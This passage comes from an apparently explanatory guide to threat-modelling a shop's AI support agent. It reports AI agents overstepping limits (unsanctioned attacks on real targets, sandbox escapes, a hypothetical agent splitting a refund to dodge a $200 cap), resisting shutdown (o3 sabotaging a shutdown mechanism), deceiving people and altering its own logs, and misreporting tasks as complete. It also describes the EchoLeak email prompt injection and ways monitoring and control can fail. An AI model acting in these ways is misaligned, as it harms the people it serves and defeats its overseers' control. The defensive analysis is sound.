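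Researchers at Aim Labs found a real attack of this kind, EchoLeak, in Microsoft Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's email and documents. An outsider sent the user an email containing hidden instructions, and the user didn't have to open the email for the attack to work. When the user later asked Copilot to summarize recent mail, Copilot retrieved that email and followed the instructions. Its answer caused the user's browser to send private content to the outsider. The attack became public in June 2025 with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

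Schneider goes through the components as a typical reviewer might, and each one passes. The mail system authenticated its connections, the search step filtered what it retrieved, only authorized users could reach the model, and the tools checked permissions against an approved list. This is Schneider's reconstruction, so it is evidence that such a review can miss the attack, but not that Microsoft's own review did.

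The path was unsafe because it relied on the assumption that retrieved email could inform an answer but not direct it, and no single component's reviewer had to defend that assumption. The route for data to leave was just as easy to miss, because few people would list "displaying an answer" among an assistant's tools for communicating with the outside world. If a team leaves it off the list, Copilot appears to pass Willison's test. The support agent's assumption 6 has the same weakness, because a review of the network settings for the agent's own software would not cover the program that displays its replies.

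*A Systematic Survey* argues for this point more generally. It divides an agent system into seven layers and offers a proof that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. The result depends on how cleanly the layers separate, but a monitor that reads a session's full record may cover several. The survey also found that none of the benchmarks it covered tested attacks that unfold across sessions, so nobody knows how well existing defenses would handle the false note.

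### What MAESTRO, OWASP and MITRE ATLAS add

Three public frameworks can help a team check its map, and they are less interchangeable than they look.

MAESTRO, which Huang published through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, is best for finding parts of the system that an asset list has missed. It divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents. The threats it lists under observability include leaks through logs and tampering with monitoring data. The shop's monitoring system holds a copy of every customer email, which makes it an asset, but the first list left it out. MAESTRO is long, however. It names thirteen threats for the ecosystem layer alone, including manipulation of agents' pricing, which a shop with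 one agent can skip.

The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from a nonprofit known for its lists of web security risks, gives teams shared names for the risks they find and suggests mitigations. For example, the false note is a case of "memory and context poisoning". Another entry, "human-agent trust exploitation", covers people who approve whatever an agent puts in front of them. It applies to the employee who decides on refunds above $200 if they see only the agent's summary. The list doesn't cover where in its own system a team should look, so Schneider pairs it with the five zones.

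In May 2026 OWASP also matched its ten risks to the requirements of AIUC-1, an audit standard for AI agents. OWASP cautions that the matching "identifies relevance, not sufficiency", and it found eight gaps in the standard. If a safeguard matches no requirement, Schneider advises recording the attack path that justifies it, so that nobody removes it while preparing for an audit.

MITRE ATLAS, a catalog from a US nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, lists techniques that people have used against AI systems. It arranges them by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage and includes case studies. This helps a team argue that a threat is more than theoretical and choose which attacks to test. However, the catalog will always lag behind new techniques, such as the cooperation among OpenAI's agents.

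For a single agent like the shop's, the five zones and the OWASP names are probably enough to start with. The team can then use MAESTRO as a final check for missing components and ATLAS when planning its tests.

### Where NIST's guidance stands

As of early December 2026, NIST has not finished its security guidance for agents. Its newer documents are harder to find by searching for "AI" because a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead.

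In January, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) sought comment on three kinds of risk: attacks through hostile data, models with planted backdoors, and uncompromised models that still cause harm, for instance by pursuing the wrong objective. A map that covers only outsiders would omit the last of these.

The guidance most relevant to the shop is a set of "control overlays", which select and adapt controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general security catalog, for particular uses. NIST's January outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), placed the volume on agents last of five and gave 2027 as the planned completion date for the series. In late October, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed use cases.

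NIST is also working on agent identity. Its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, consists mostly of questions, such as how companies should identify agents and which existing standards need to change. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the project covers tracking where prompts and data came from but does not aim to manage access for outside agents from untrusted sources. Guidance for a shop whose customers send their own agents to request refunds would therefore have to come from a later version.

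Two documents from the autumn are more immediately usable. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) gives ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. The practices are mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that deploy them. On November 9, NIST (2026) released a new draft of its catalog of attacks on machine learning. The draft focuses on agents, adds an index of agent attacks, and is open for comment until December 18. It gives the shop a common vocabulary for its threats, but until the agent overlay appears, the shop has to decide for itself which general controls in SP 800-53 suit an agent.

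## Deciding which adversaries to assume and how capable they are

The map of the support agent shows where hostile text or commands could get in, but not who would send them or how hard they would try. The choice of safeguards depends on both. A filter that stops a bored teenager may do little against a gang that can try a thousand versions of the same email. But the shop would waste money preparing for a foreign intelligence service that has no reason to target its refunds.

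### Who might attack the support agent

*Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of an open-source agent, describes three adversaries. The first can only plant content for the agent to read, such as a web page or a file. The second supplies a plugin containing hostile code. The third is an authorized user of a shared system who tries to reach other users' data. Most companies should add human insiders, like Anderson's bank clerk, and other agents that an attacker has already compromised. The agent itself may also belong on the list, but for different reasons.

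At the shop, anyone with an email account could send hostile content. A malicious user would be a customer with a real order, so his refund requests would be hard to tell from honest ones. The insider might be the employee who approves refunds above $200.

The supplier might be the company that makes the order-lookup tool, or a criminal who has broken into that company. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an AI industry group, points out that a compromised tool can run hostile code and can also put hostile text directly in front of the model. A careless supplier can cause harm too. Deng and colleagues cite an audit that found security weaknesses in about 26% of the agent tools contributed by volunteers.

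Compromised agents are the least familiar group. Suppose an honest customer has her own AI agent email a shop about a late parcel, but somebody has hijacked the agent. Its emails come from the right address and quote the right order number, so the first assumption on the shop's list, that the person writing is the customer who placed the order, would appear to hold.

The team then describes each adversary by knowledge of the defense, access, number of attempts, money and patience:

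| Adversary | Knowledge | Access | Attempts | Money | Patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of content | How the agent's software works | Can email the agent | Thousands, from new addresses | Up to $1,000 | Days |
| Malicious customer | The same, plus refund rules learned from replies | Own account, orders and notes | About ten per account | The price of a few orders | Months |
| Tool supplier, or a criminal inside it | The tool's code and permissions | Whatever the tool can reach | One bad update may be enough | Large, because one update reaches many shops | Months |
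| Support employee | The limits, the logs and who checks them | Refund approvals and customer notes | A few, each resembling normal work | Very little | Years |
| Customer's hijacked agent | Everything in the customer's mailbox | The customer's address and order numbers | Many, within minutes | Little per customer | Hours to months |

Under Kerckhoffs's rule, the shop should assume every adversary knows how the agent works. The number of attempts matters most for safeguards that sometimes miss. If a filter misses one hostile email in a hundred, an attacker who sends a hundred has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the attempts are independent. An attacker who learns from the failures should do better.

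The $200 limit makes it easy to underestimate how much a thief would spend on attacking the shop. Without a daily cap, a thief with a method that works repeatedly could spend thousands and still make a profit.

Every cell in the table is an assumption that needs evidence. The least supported is probably "about ten per account", because nobody at the shop has tested how many odd requests a customer can make before someone notices.

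### RAND's five levels

A phrase like "well-funded attacker" means different things to different people. RAND, a US policy research institute, offered a common scale in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report is about preventing the theft of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, but its scale is useful for other targets. RAND calls the levels operational capacity, or OC, and gives each one a rough size:

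| Level | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | An amateur's attempt | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | A professional hacker looking for an easy target | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| OC4 | A routine operation by a leading state-backed group | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

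The budget is for a single operation. Attackers at the higher levels also start with more resources, such as existing hacking infrastructure or a government's power to intercept communications. RAND pairs the scale with five security levels, so a system at the third security level should probably stop attackers up to OC3.

Most of the shop's adversaries are at OC1 or OC2. A criminal group that has broken into a tool supplier would be at OC3, and so would the support employee, whose access makes up for his lack of money.

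### Leaving out the strongest attackers

Some developers deliberately exclude the top of this scale. Anthropic's May 2025 ASL-3 security standard covers criminal gangs, terrorist organizations, corporate spies and states that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes "sophisticated insiders" (employees who can get access to the systems that handle the weights), states that specifically target Anthropic, and a small number of other groups with resources similar to those states. The standard therefore roughly commits Anthropic to stopping OC3, apart from the best-placed insiders. Anthropic excluded the strongest outside groups on the grounds that a stolen model should add little to the harm they could already do. That reason weakens as models improve, so this kind of exclusion should be dated.

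In more recent work on agents, Deng and colleagues exclude attackers by method instead of by strength. They trust the host computer, the core of the agent and the model's weights, and they leave out attempts to flood the network and attempts to trick people outside the agent's own channels. These exclusions are reasonable in a study of one agent's software, but if the shop copied them, it would leave out a fraudster who emails the agent and then phones the employee who approves large refunds.

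The main argument for excluding strong attackers is the cost of defending against them. A small shop couldn't afford defenses that would stop an OC5 operation, and trying to stop one would slow down every refund. Preparing for strong attackers can also distract a company from ordinary ones, as it did at the British banks. Recent attacks partly support this argument. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in November 2026 that attackers were using AI much more, but said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

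RAND's levels of attacker capability tie ability to headcount and money, on the reasonable assumption that a difficult attack needs many experts. AI weakens that link, which gives defenders a reason to plan for skilled attackers who have few people and little money. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning about AI. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads it as a sign that the agencies no longer think strong offensive AI can be kept from malicious actors. The FBI has since warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups are using the same AI attack tool. A defender who knows that an attacker is a criminal rather than a state-sponsored group can therefore infer less about the attacker's methods than before.

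The two arguments concern separate assumptions, an attacker's goals and an attacker's abilities, and each is right about one of them. Only the abilities are changing quickly. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. The shop can leave out intelligence services because they don't want its money, but it shouldn't leave out a technique just because only an intelligence service could use it last year.

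A company whose agent handles medical records or weapons designs can't exclude state attackers on these grounds. Whoever approves an exclusion should also write down what would limit the damage if it turned out to be wrong. For the shop, a daily cap on refunds would help against an attacker of any skill, as long as the attacker couldn't change it.

### How fast assumptions about capability expire

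In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", UK AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a small company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The network was weakly defended, with nobody looking for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so UK AISI said it could not be sure the model could attack a well-defended system. A team writing a threat model that month could reasonably have assumed that a hardened network would keep out an AI working alone.

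The assumption held for about seven months at most. UK AISI spent five months building a harder simulation, Zero Energy, with the US security company SpecterOps. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (UK AISI, 2026) describes it as a company network with its own threat model, a security design review and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs from November 10 to 13. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face incident, failed every time.

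GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. RAND assumes an amateur has a budget of $1,000, which would pay for five such runs. However, an amateur could not have bought these runs, because UK AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the fullest list of the test's other limits. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security staff and no AI system responding to alarms. UK AISI had turned off one Windows defense that did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. The models had one narrow goal, to gain administrator control of the research systems. A setup error also let them reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines.

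These limits make the result strong evidence about a small, unmonitored network, but much weaker evidence about a company whose staff respond to alarms. In an outside test in September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the "Elite" ones. Zero Energy may also understate the danger, because UK AISI noted that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could all improve the results.

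UK AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last "a lot longer". UK AISI also tracks the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete with 80% reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded the earlier projections. Over seven months, the length would grow by about 80% at the slower rate and nearly triple at the faster one.

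Attackers are already using these abilities, though so far in unspectacular ways. On November 24, the NCSC warned of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combine red-teaming software, designed for authorized test attacks, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. But attackers can now search for them quickly, exhaustively and cheaply, so a forgotten password that might once have gone unnoticed for years can turn up in minutes. These attacks are also noisy, which helps defenders, but the NCSC warns that this may not last.

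For the support agent's profiles, the warning affects the attempts and patience columns more than the knowledge column, because a fraudster who used to give up after an afternoon can now leave software running for a month.

On November 3, experts had not yet seen an increase in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered weaknesses, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a rise that had begun in September. The two statements concern slightly different things, but they suggest that reports of attacks arrive weeks or months after the attacks begin, so a team that waits for such reports before revising its assumptions will be late.

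### Working out an expiry date

A team can estimate in advance when an assumption about attackers will go out of date. The estimate relies on the difference between closed models, which a company runs on its own computers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, block dangerous requests and ban users. Nobody can do that once the weights are public, and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the safeguards in recent open models barely slowed its tests.

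The team starts with the month in which a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, first showed the capability. It then adds the time that open-weight models take to catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated this lag at six to seven months in October 2026, by comparing the best open model on its cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, with the best earlier closed models. The result is the month when any criminal may be able to download a model with the capability, and the review should take place before then.

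Suppose the shop adds a seventh assumption, that an outsider working alone cannot take over the shop's own network. If the network is small and weakly defended, the starting month is April 2026. Adding six to seven months gives October or November 2026, so the review was due by the end of September and is now overdue.

If the shop has hardened its network, the starting month is later. UK AISI published its Zero Energy results in December, but one of the two successful models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was unveiled on September 3, according to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi. Counting from September, the capability would be expected to spread in March or April 2027, so the review is due by the end of February. Counting from December would put the expected spread three months later, in June or July.

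| Capability | First shown | Open models, 6–7 months later | Open models, 4 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over a small, weakly defended network | April 2026 | October–November 2026 | August 2026 |
| Taking over a small, hardened network that nobody is watching | September 2026 | March–April 2027 | January 2027 |

The last column assumes a four-month lag, the low end of UK AISI's estimate. In July 2026 the institute put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On that assumption, the shop should review even a hardened network this December.

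### Why the estimate may be wrong

Attackers may get a capability sooner than calculated. Some of the attackers in the NCSC's warning bought access to commercial models from illegal resellers instead of waiting for open ones. Safeguards may still block some of their requests, but for a criminal who gets around them, the lag is close to zero. UK AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. A company may also have a capable model for some time before announcing it, which would make the calculation's starting month too late.

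Open models can already build working attacks. In a late October report, Epoch AI describes how GLM-5.3 did so from security fixes for the Firefox browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, so a company that relies on installing updates promptly can be attacked before there is an update to install.

The capability might also take longer to spread. Each estimate compares overall scores, but a model that matches an older rival on short exercises can fall behind in a long attack. In UK AISI's tests, GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was four months behind on short tasks but almost seven months behind on The Last Ones, where it stalled partway through. The institute also cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.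 The capabilities in the table come from the April jump and a later one, so the past lag is least reliable for predicting when they will spread.

The lag also depends on a few companies continuing to release the weights of their best models. Epoch AI's October figure is based on one model from one company. If Z.ai and its competitors stopped releasing weights, or governments stopped them, the lag could grow quickly.

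Capability tests also introduce measurement errors. UK AISI has found that raising a test's compute limit changes both a model's score and how fast the frontier appears to move. It has also found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, so some scores may be too high. Both problems can affect open and closed models, so it is unclear which way they bias comparisons between the two.

Reviewing the assumption too late is worse for the shop than reviewing it too early. An early review takes an afternoon and ends with a new review date, but if the review is late, the shop may be relying on attackers lacking a skill that a free download already provides. The shop should therefore use the four-month figure, and write the starting month and the lag beside the assumption so that its owner can recalculate the date when a new estimate comes out.

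## Deciding whether the agent itself belongs in the threat model

The shop's table lists five adversaries, and the support agent isn't one of them. But suppose the shop owes an honest customer $350 for a broken lamp. A refund above $200 needs an employee's approval, but the employee is away and the customer is getting impatient, so the agent pays her $175 twice. The agent has bypassed the limit, even though nobody attacked the shop and the customer got what she was owed.

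Whether the agent itself belongs in the threat model depends on how the team regards it. The team may see it as a trusted program that outsiders may trick, an unreliable component that may exceed its authority to finish a task, or a possible insider that may act against its operator.

### A trusted program that outsiders may trick

Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone gets to misuse authority they don't have themselves. The programmer Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the example of a compiler that had permission to write files in a folder that also held billing records. A user who didn't have permission to change those records told the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name. The compiler, which had no way to distinguish its own authority from the user's, overwrote the records.

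A team can leave the agent itself out of the threat model and defend only against outsiders who exploit it, for example through prompt injection. Such a team trusts the model and the user's instructions, and distrusts text from anywhere else. It filters incoming content, checks plugins before installing them, and limits what the agent may do after reading a stranger's message. The agent loses little usefulness, because it keeps broad permissions whenever it works only from its user's instructions.

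An agent that exceeds its authority when nobody has planted anything would be evidence against this view. Deng and colleagues declare the model's weights trusted in their study of the open-source agent OpenClaw, but they describe such a case. Although each step seemed justifiable on its own, a basic request for a security check escalated into unauthorized firewall changes and a stopped service, and ended with the whole system inaccessible.

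Trusting the weights means assuming that nobody has tampered with the model, which is a narrower assumption than trusting everything the model does. But the study's three adversaries are all people, so its threat model doesn't account for the study's own outage. The shop would have the same gap if it relied on an email filter, because the customer's email about the lamp contained nothing hostile.

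### An unreliable component that may exceed its authority

NIST allowed for this view in its January request for information, which included harm from uncompromised models. One of its examples is specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the wording of a goal or rule but defeats its purpose. The two payments of $175 are a small instance of this. NIST was asking for comments, so the request is evidence that the agency took the risk seriously, but not of how common the risk is.

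Here the team trusts the agent to attempt its task but not to respect its limits, so software outside the model has to enforce them. The shop's payment software would count refunds per order instead of per payment. The agent would have only the permissions its current task needs, and an employee would approve anything irreversible. NIST also asks about ways to undo an agent's actions. Undoing actions should work better against overreach than against theft, because an agent only trying to finish its task has no reason to make the damage permanent.

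The team should also tell the agent its limits and give it an acceptable way to stop, such as a queue for cases it cannot finish.

The drawback is that more customers wait for a person and the agent has less room to improvise, which is much of the reason for using one. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, a 2026 paper by Anthropic researchers O'Rahilly and Kaviani, describes the trade-off: each permission makes an agent more useful but increases the harm its mistakes could do.

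These controls would be stricter than necessary if overreach stayed close to zero under realistic conditions across several model changes. They would be too weak if an agent pursued goals unrelated to its task, or behaved well only when it thought someone was watching.

### A possible insider that may act against its operator

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from advanced AI, asked NIST to go further. Its *NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026) warns of a "synthetic insider threat": an agent with legitimate access that pursues its own aims through steps that are each permitted. Defenses against intruders don't apply because the agent's access is authorized, and it doesn't socialize with colleagues who might notice something odd. Mallah adds that the understanding an agent needs to work in a complicated organization would also help it figure out how that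 organization monitors it.

Mallah's rule is "untrusted by default", so the team trusts only the controls outside the model. It relies first on deterministic controls, which follow fixed rules in code, and uses AI reviewers only as a supplement, because an agent that can deceive people might also deceive another model. Permissions expire unless somebody renews them, and the agent can't pass them on. Monitoring software can shut the agent down without waiting for approval. The team also treats a gradual build-up of credentials and stored knowledge as a warning, even if no single action has raised an alert. At the shop, the refund log would have to come from the payment company, because the agent could leave entries out of its own log.

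Treating the agent as a possible adversary is the most demanding view to act on. Its notes on customers now count as a place where it could hide things. Renewing permissions takes staff time, and a false alarm leaves customers without replies. People would also have to keep doing some of the work themselves.

It is also hard to say what would count against this view. Good behavior in a test is weak evidence if the agent may be behaving well because it has recognized the test, as Mallah points out. Better evidence would be a long period of good behavior in realistic work, where the agent had opportunities to misbehave and no sign that anyone was watching, or tests showing that the model can't plan and conceal such a scheme. A team that treats its agent as an insider should decide in advance which results would justify relaxing its controls. Otherwise it will keep them indefinitely without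 learning whether it needs them.

Mallah's argument is stronger on ability than on motive. He cites tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs, but resisting shutdown in a test is very different from working against an employer over a long period.

### How often agents overreach without an attacker

UK AISI's *Incident Report* has the best figures from the live internet. It covers tests that the institute stopped in July 2026, in which seven models were given a cybersecurity challenge across a total of 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of those 10 runs involved its Claude Mythos 5.

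UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the challenge appear unsolvable to the agent within the permitted scope. But other agents had the instructions they needed and still overreached.

After its own incidents that summer, Anthropic simulated the one involving Mythos 5. In the simulation, the only solution was outside the permitted scope. The models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

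Siren, which O'Rahilly and Kaviani published in November, is closer to ordinary work. It gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something useful outside. It covers more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 flawed sandboxes, according to Yang (2026) in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews. The prompts may press the model to hurry or to search widely, but they never authorize it to leave the sandbox. Siren separately records whether the model reaches outside, whether it uses what it finds there, and whether it does so without reasonable grounds to think this is allowed, which Anthropic calls misaligned use.

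| Test | Model | How often |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI: unsanctioned action on the live internet | Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 runs (21%) |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 runs (3%) |
| | Five other models | 0 of 44 runs |
| Anthropic: severely harmful action in a simulation with no permitted solution | Mythos 5 | About 80% |
| | Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | About 30% |
| Siren: reaching outside the sandbox | Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 | 21–32% |
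| Siren: misaligned use | Mythos 5 | 25.8% |
| | Mythos 5.1 | 12.7% |
| | Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 | 0.6–1.6% |

Mythos 5's overreach rate is 21%, 26% or about 80% depending on the test, so a team can't look up one rate for a model and copy it into a threat model. The 21% is also less certain than it looks, because some agents in UK AISI's tests found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. The nine runs were therefore not independent cases.

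In the Siren results for the newest models, misaligned use has become rare, but the models still reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Anyone relying on a sandbox to contain an agent should plan around the second, higher figure.

According to Yang, models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when the system prompt described the sandbox, stated its limits and told them to stop and report when they lacked permission. Anthropic also gave the models a tool for reporting weaknesses and had each action checked against the user's intent before it ran. With all three measures, misaligned use fell to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5. Anthropic warns that these figures are not real-world probabilities and that the measures do not replace a properly configured sandbox.

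This is some evidence that the models are unreliable components and not insiders, since an insider would have no reason to obey a rule just because it was written down. However, a model that suspects it is being tested might also follow the rules. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI both found that newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, but disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being tested.

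Newer models do not always behave better than older ones. In September, UK AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

### METR's review and why its conclusion expires

Few companies can study a model closely enough to tell whether it might be an insider, so most depend on its developer and on outside reviewers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists "misalignment in high-stakes settings" as a threat model. It argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout without anyone knowing. Anthropic rated the overall risk as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists from ai.rud.is, notes that the previous rating was "very low".

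Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

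The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

A model could be safe because it isn't inclined to do harm, because safeguards would stop it, or because it isn't capable enough to succeed. Only the last reason is sure to weaken as developers improve their models, and METR mainly relied on it. METR (2025) had also cited limited capabilities when it agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 was low. Such a conclusion may fail with little warning, because relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, which Anthropic itself lists as a limitation.

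The margin appears to be shrinking. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on much more non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. That danger is different from a disloyal agent, but more capable models make both more serious.

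The shop can put a date on this assumption, as it did with its assumptions about outsiders, but it should also review this one before every change of model. A criminal may have to wait months for an open model to catch up, while the shop gets the new capabilities on the day it upgrades its own agent. METR's verdict covers only catastrophes, so a low rating is no reason to expect that an agent will respect a $200 limit.

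### Whether planning for a hostile agent is worth the cost

The main objection to treating the agent as a threat is that the controls are expensive and the danger is speculative. Considerable evidence supports this objection. In 2025 Anthropic compared misaligned agents to insider threats but knew of no instances in real deployments. It later described four more kinds of failure, including agents that covertly changed code, all in simulations. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, and found no further cases as severe. In the four incidents it did find, the models never pursued anything beyond their assigned exercise or tried to hide the evidence.

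The UK AISI incident is harder to dismiss because an agent tried to deceive real people and altered its earlier activity to look harmless. UK AISI attributes this to the agent's persistence with its task. The agent behaved much like a dishonest insider, but as far as anyone can tell, it was only trying to solve the challenge.

So the best reply to the objection doesn't depend on hostile intent. OpenClaw's outage began with a harmless request, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to fool a scoring program. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, and METR believes most of them happened in real use rather than in tests. Because 21 of them come from Anthropic's reports on its own models, the list is better evidence of which companies disclose such incidents than of whose agents overreach most. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of live agents in February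 2026, found several cases in which agents reported a task as complete when the system's state showed otherwise. If the support agent writes "refund paid" and no money has moved, the customer is equally badly off whether the agent lied or made a mistake.

Including the agent in the threat model also takes less extra work than the objection implies, because many controls work regardless of the cause. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's example of credentials that never enter an agent's sandbox, so no user, attacker or model can steal them from there. The shop needs a refund cap per order to stop fraudsters anyway, and the same cap stops the agent from paying $175 twice.

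These controls may still be needed as models improve. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often by getting around restrictions nobody thought to write down.

The reply doesn't justify everything on Mallah's list, however. Long covert observation and a strict limit on the role of AI reviewers are worthwhile mainly if the agent might deliberately defeat the other controls. The evidence for that is still thin, so a company can reasonably decide to go without them. But a company whose agents train other models, maintain its security software or can edit their own logs should adopt both measures, because the damage from guessing wrong could be impossible to reverse.

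For the shop, the sensible choice is to treat the agent as an unreliable component and to put what it still takes on trust in writing:

| No. | Assumption | Evidence | Owner | Sign that it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | The agent may exceed its limits to finish a task, but it does not work against the shop or deliberately hide what it has done. | Developer's tests and METR's review, both of earlier models; none from the shop's own agent. | Platform engineer | The payment company's records show refunds that are missing from the agent's log. |

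## Turning the threat model into layers of security

The shop now has a list of adversaries and eight written assumptions, but no new safeguards. For each threat, it has to decide what would prevent the attack, what would reveal it if prevention failed, and what would limit the loss in the meantime. The answers for the support agent might look like this:

| Threat | Prevention | Detection | Limit on damage |
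|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in an email ask for another customer's orders. | The database returns only the orders of the customer whose email the agent is answering. | The query log records refused lookups. | Replies go only to the address on the order. |
| A false note waives the return rule. | Notes hold only a date and a type of request. | A daily check compares refunds with returned parcels. | Each customer has a monthly refund cap. |
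| The agent splits a large refund into small ones. | The payment software adds up all refunds on an order. | A second refund on one order raises an alert. | Refunds wait a day, so staff can cancel them. |
| An update makes the order-lookup tool hostile. | The shop installs only versions it has tested. | The tool contacts an unlisted address. | The tool has no payment credentials. |
| An employee approves refunds for friends. | Large refunds need a second employee. | A manager checks a sample every month. | Each employee has a daily cap. |

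A row for every threat is useful because a stack with a good overall score may leave one kind of attack untouched. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) counted security findings in an AI system under four configurations. It found 40 with no defenses, 25 when the system only refused bad requests, and 6 when it only had limits on usage, request rate and choice of model. All six were cases of excessive agency, where a system can do more than it should, and only the full stack removed them. For an agent that pays out money, those six could matter more than the other 34.

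### Why prompt injection calls for limits on damage

SQL injection is an older attack in which an attacker types a command into a form field, such as the one for a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterized queries, which keep the typed text separate from the program's own command so that the database never runs the text. After a decade of breaches, the attack is now rare on websites.

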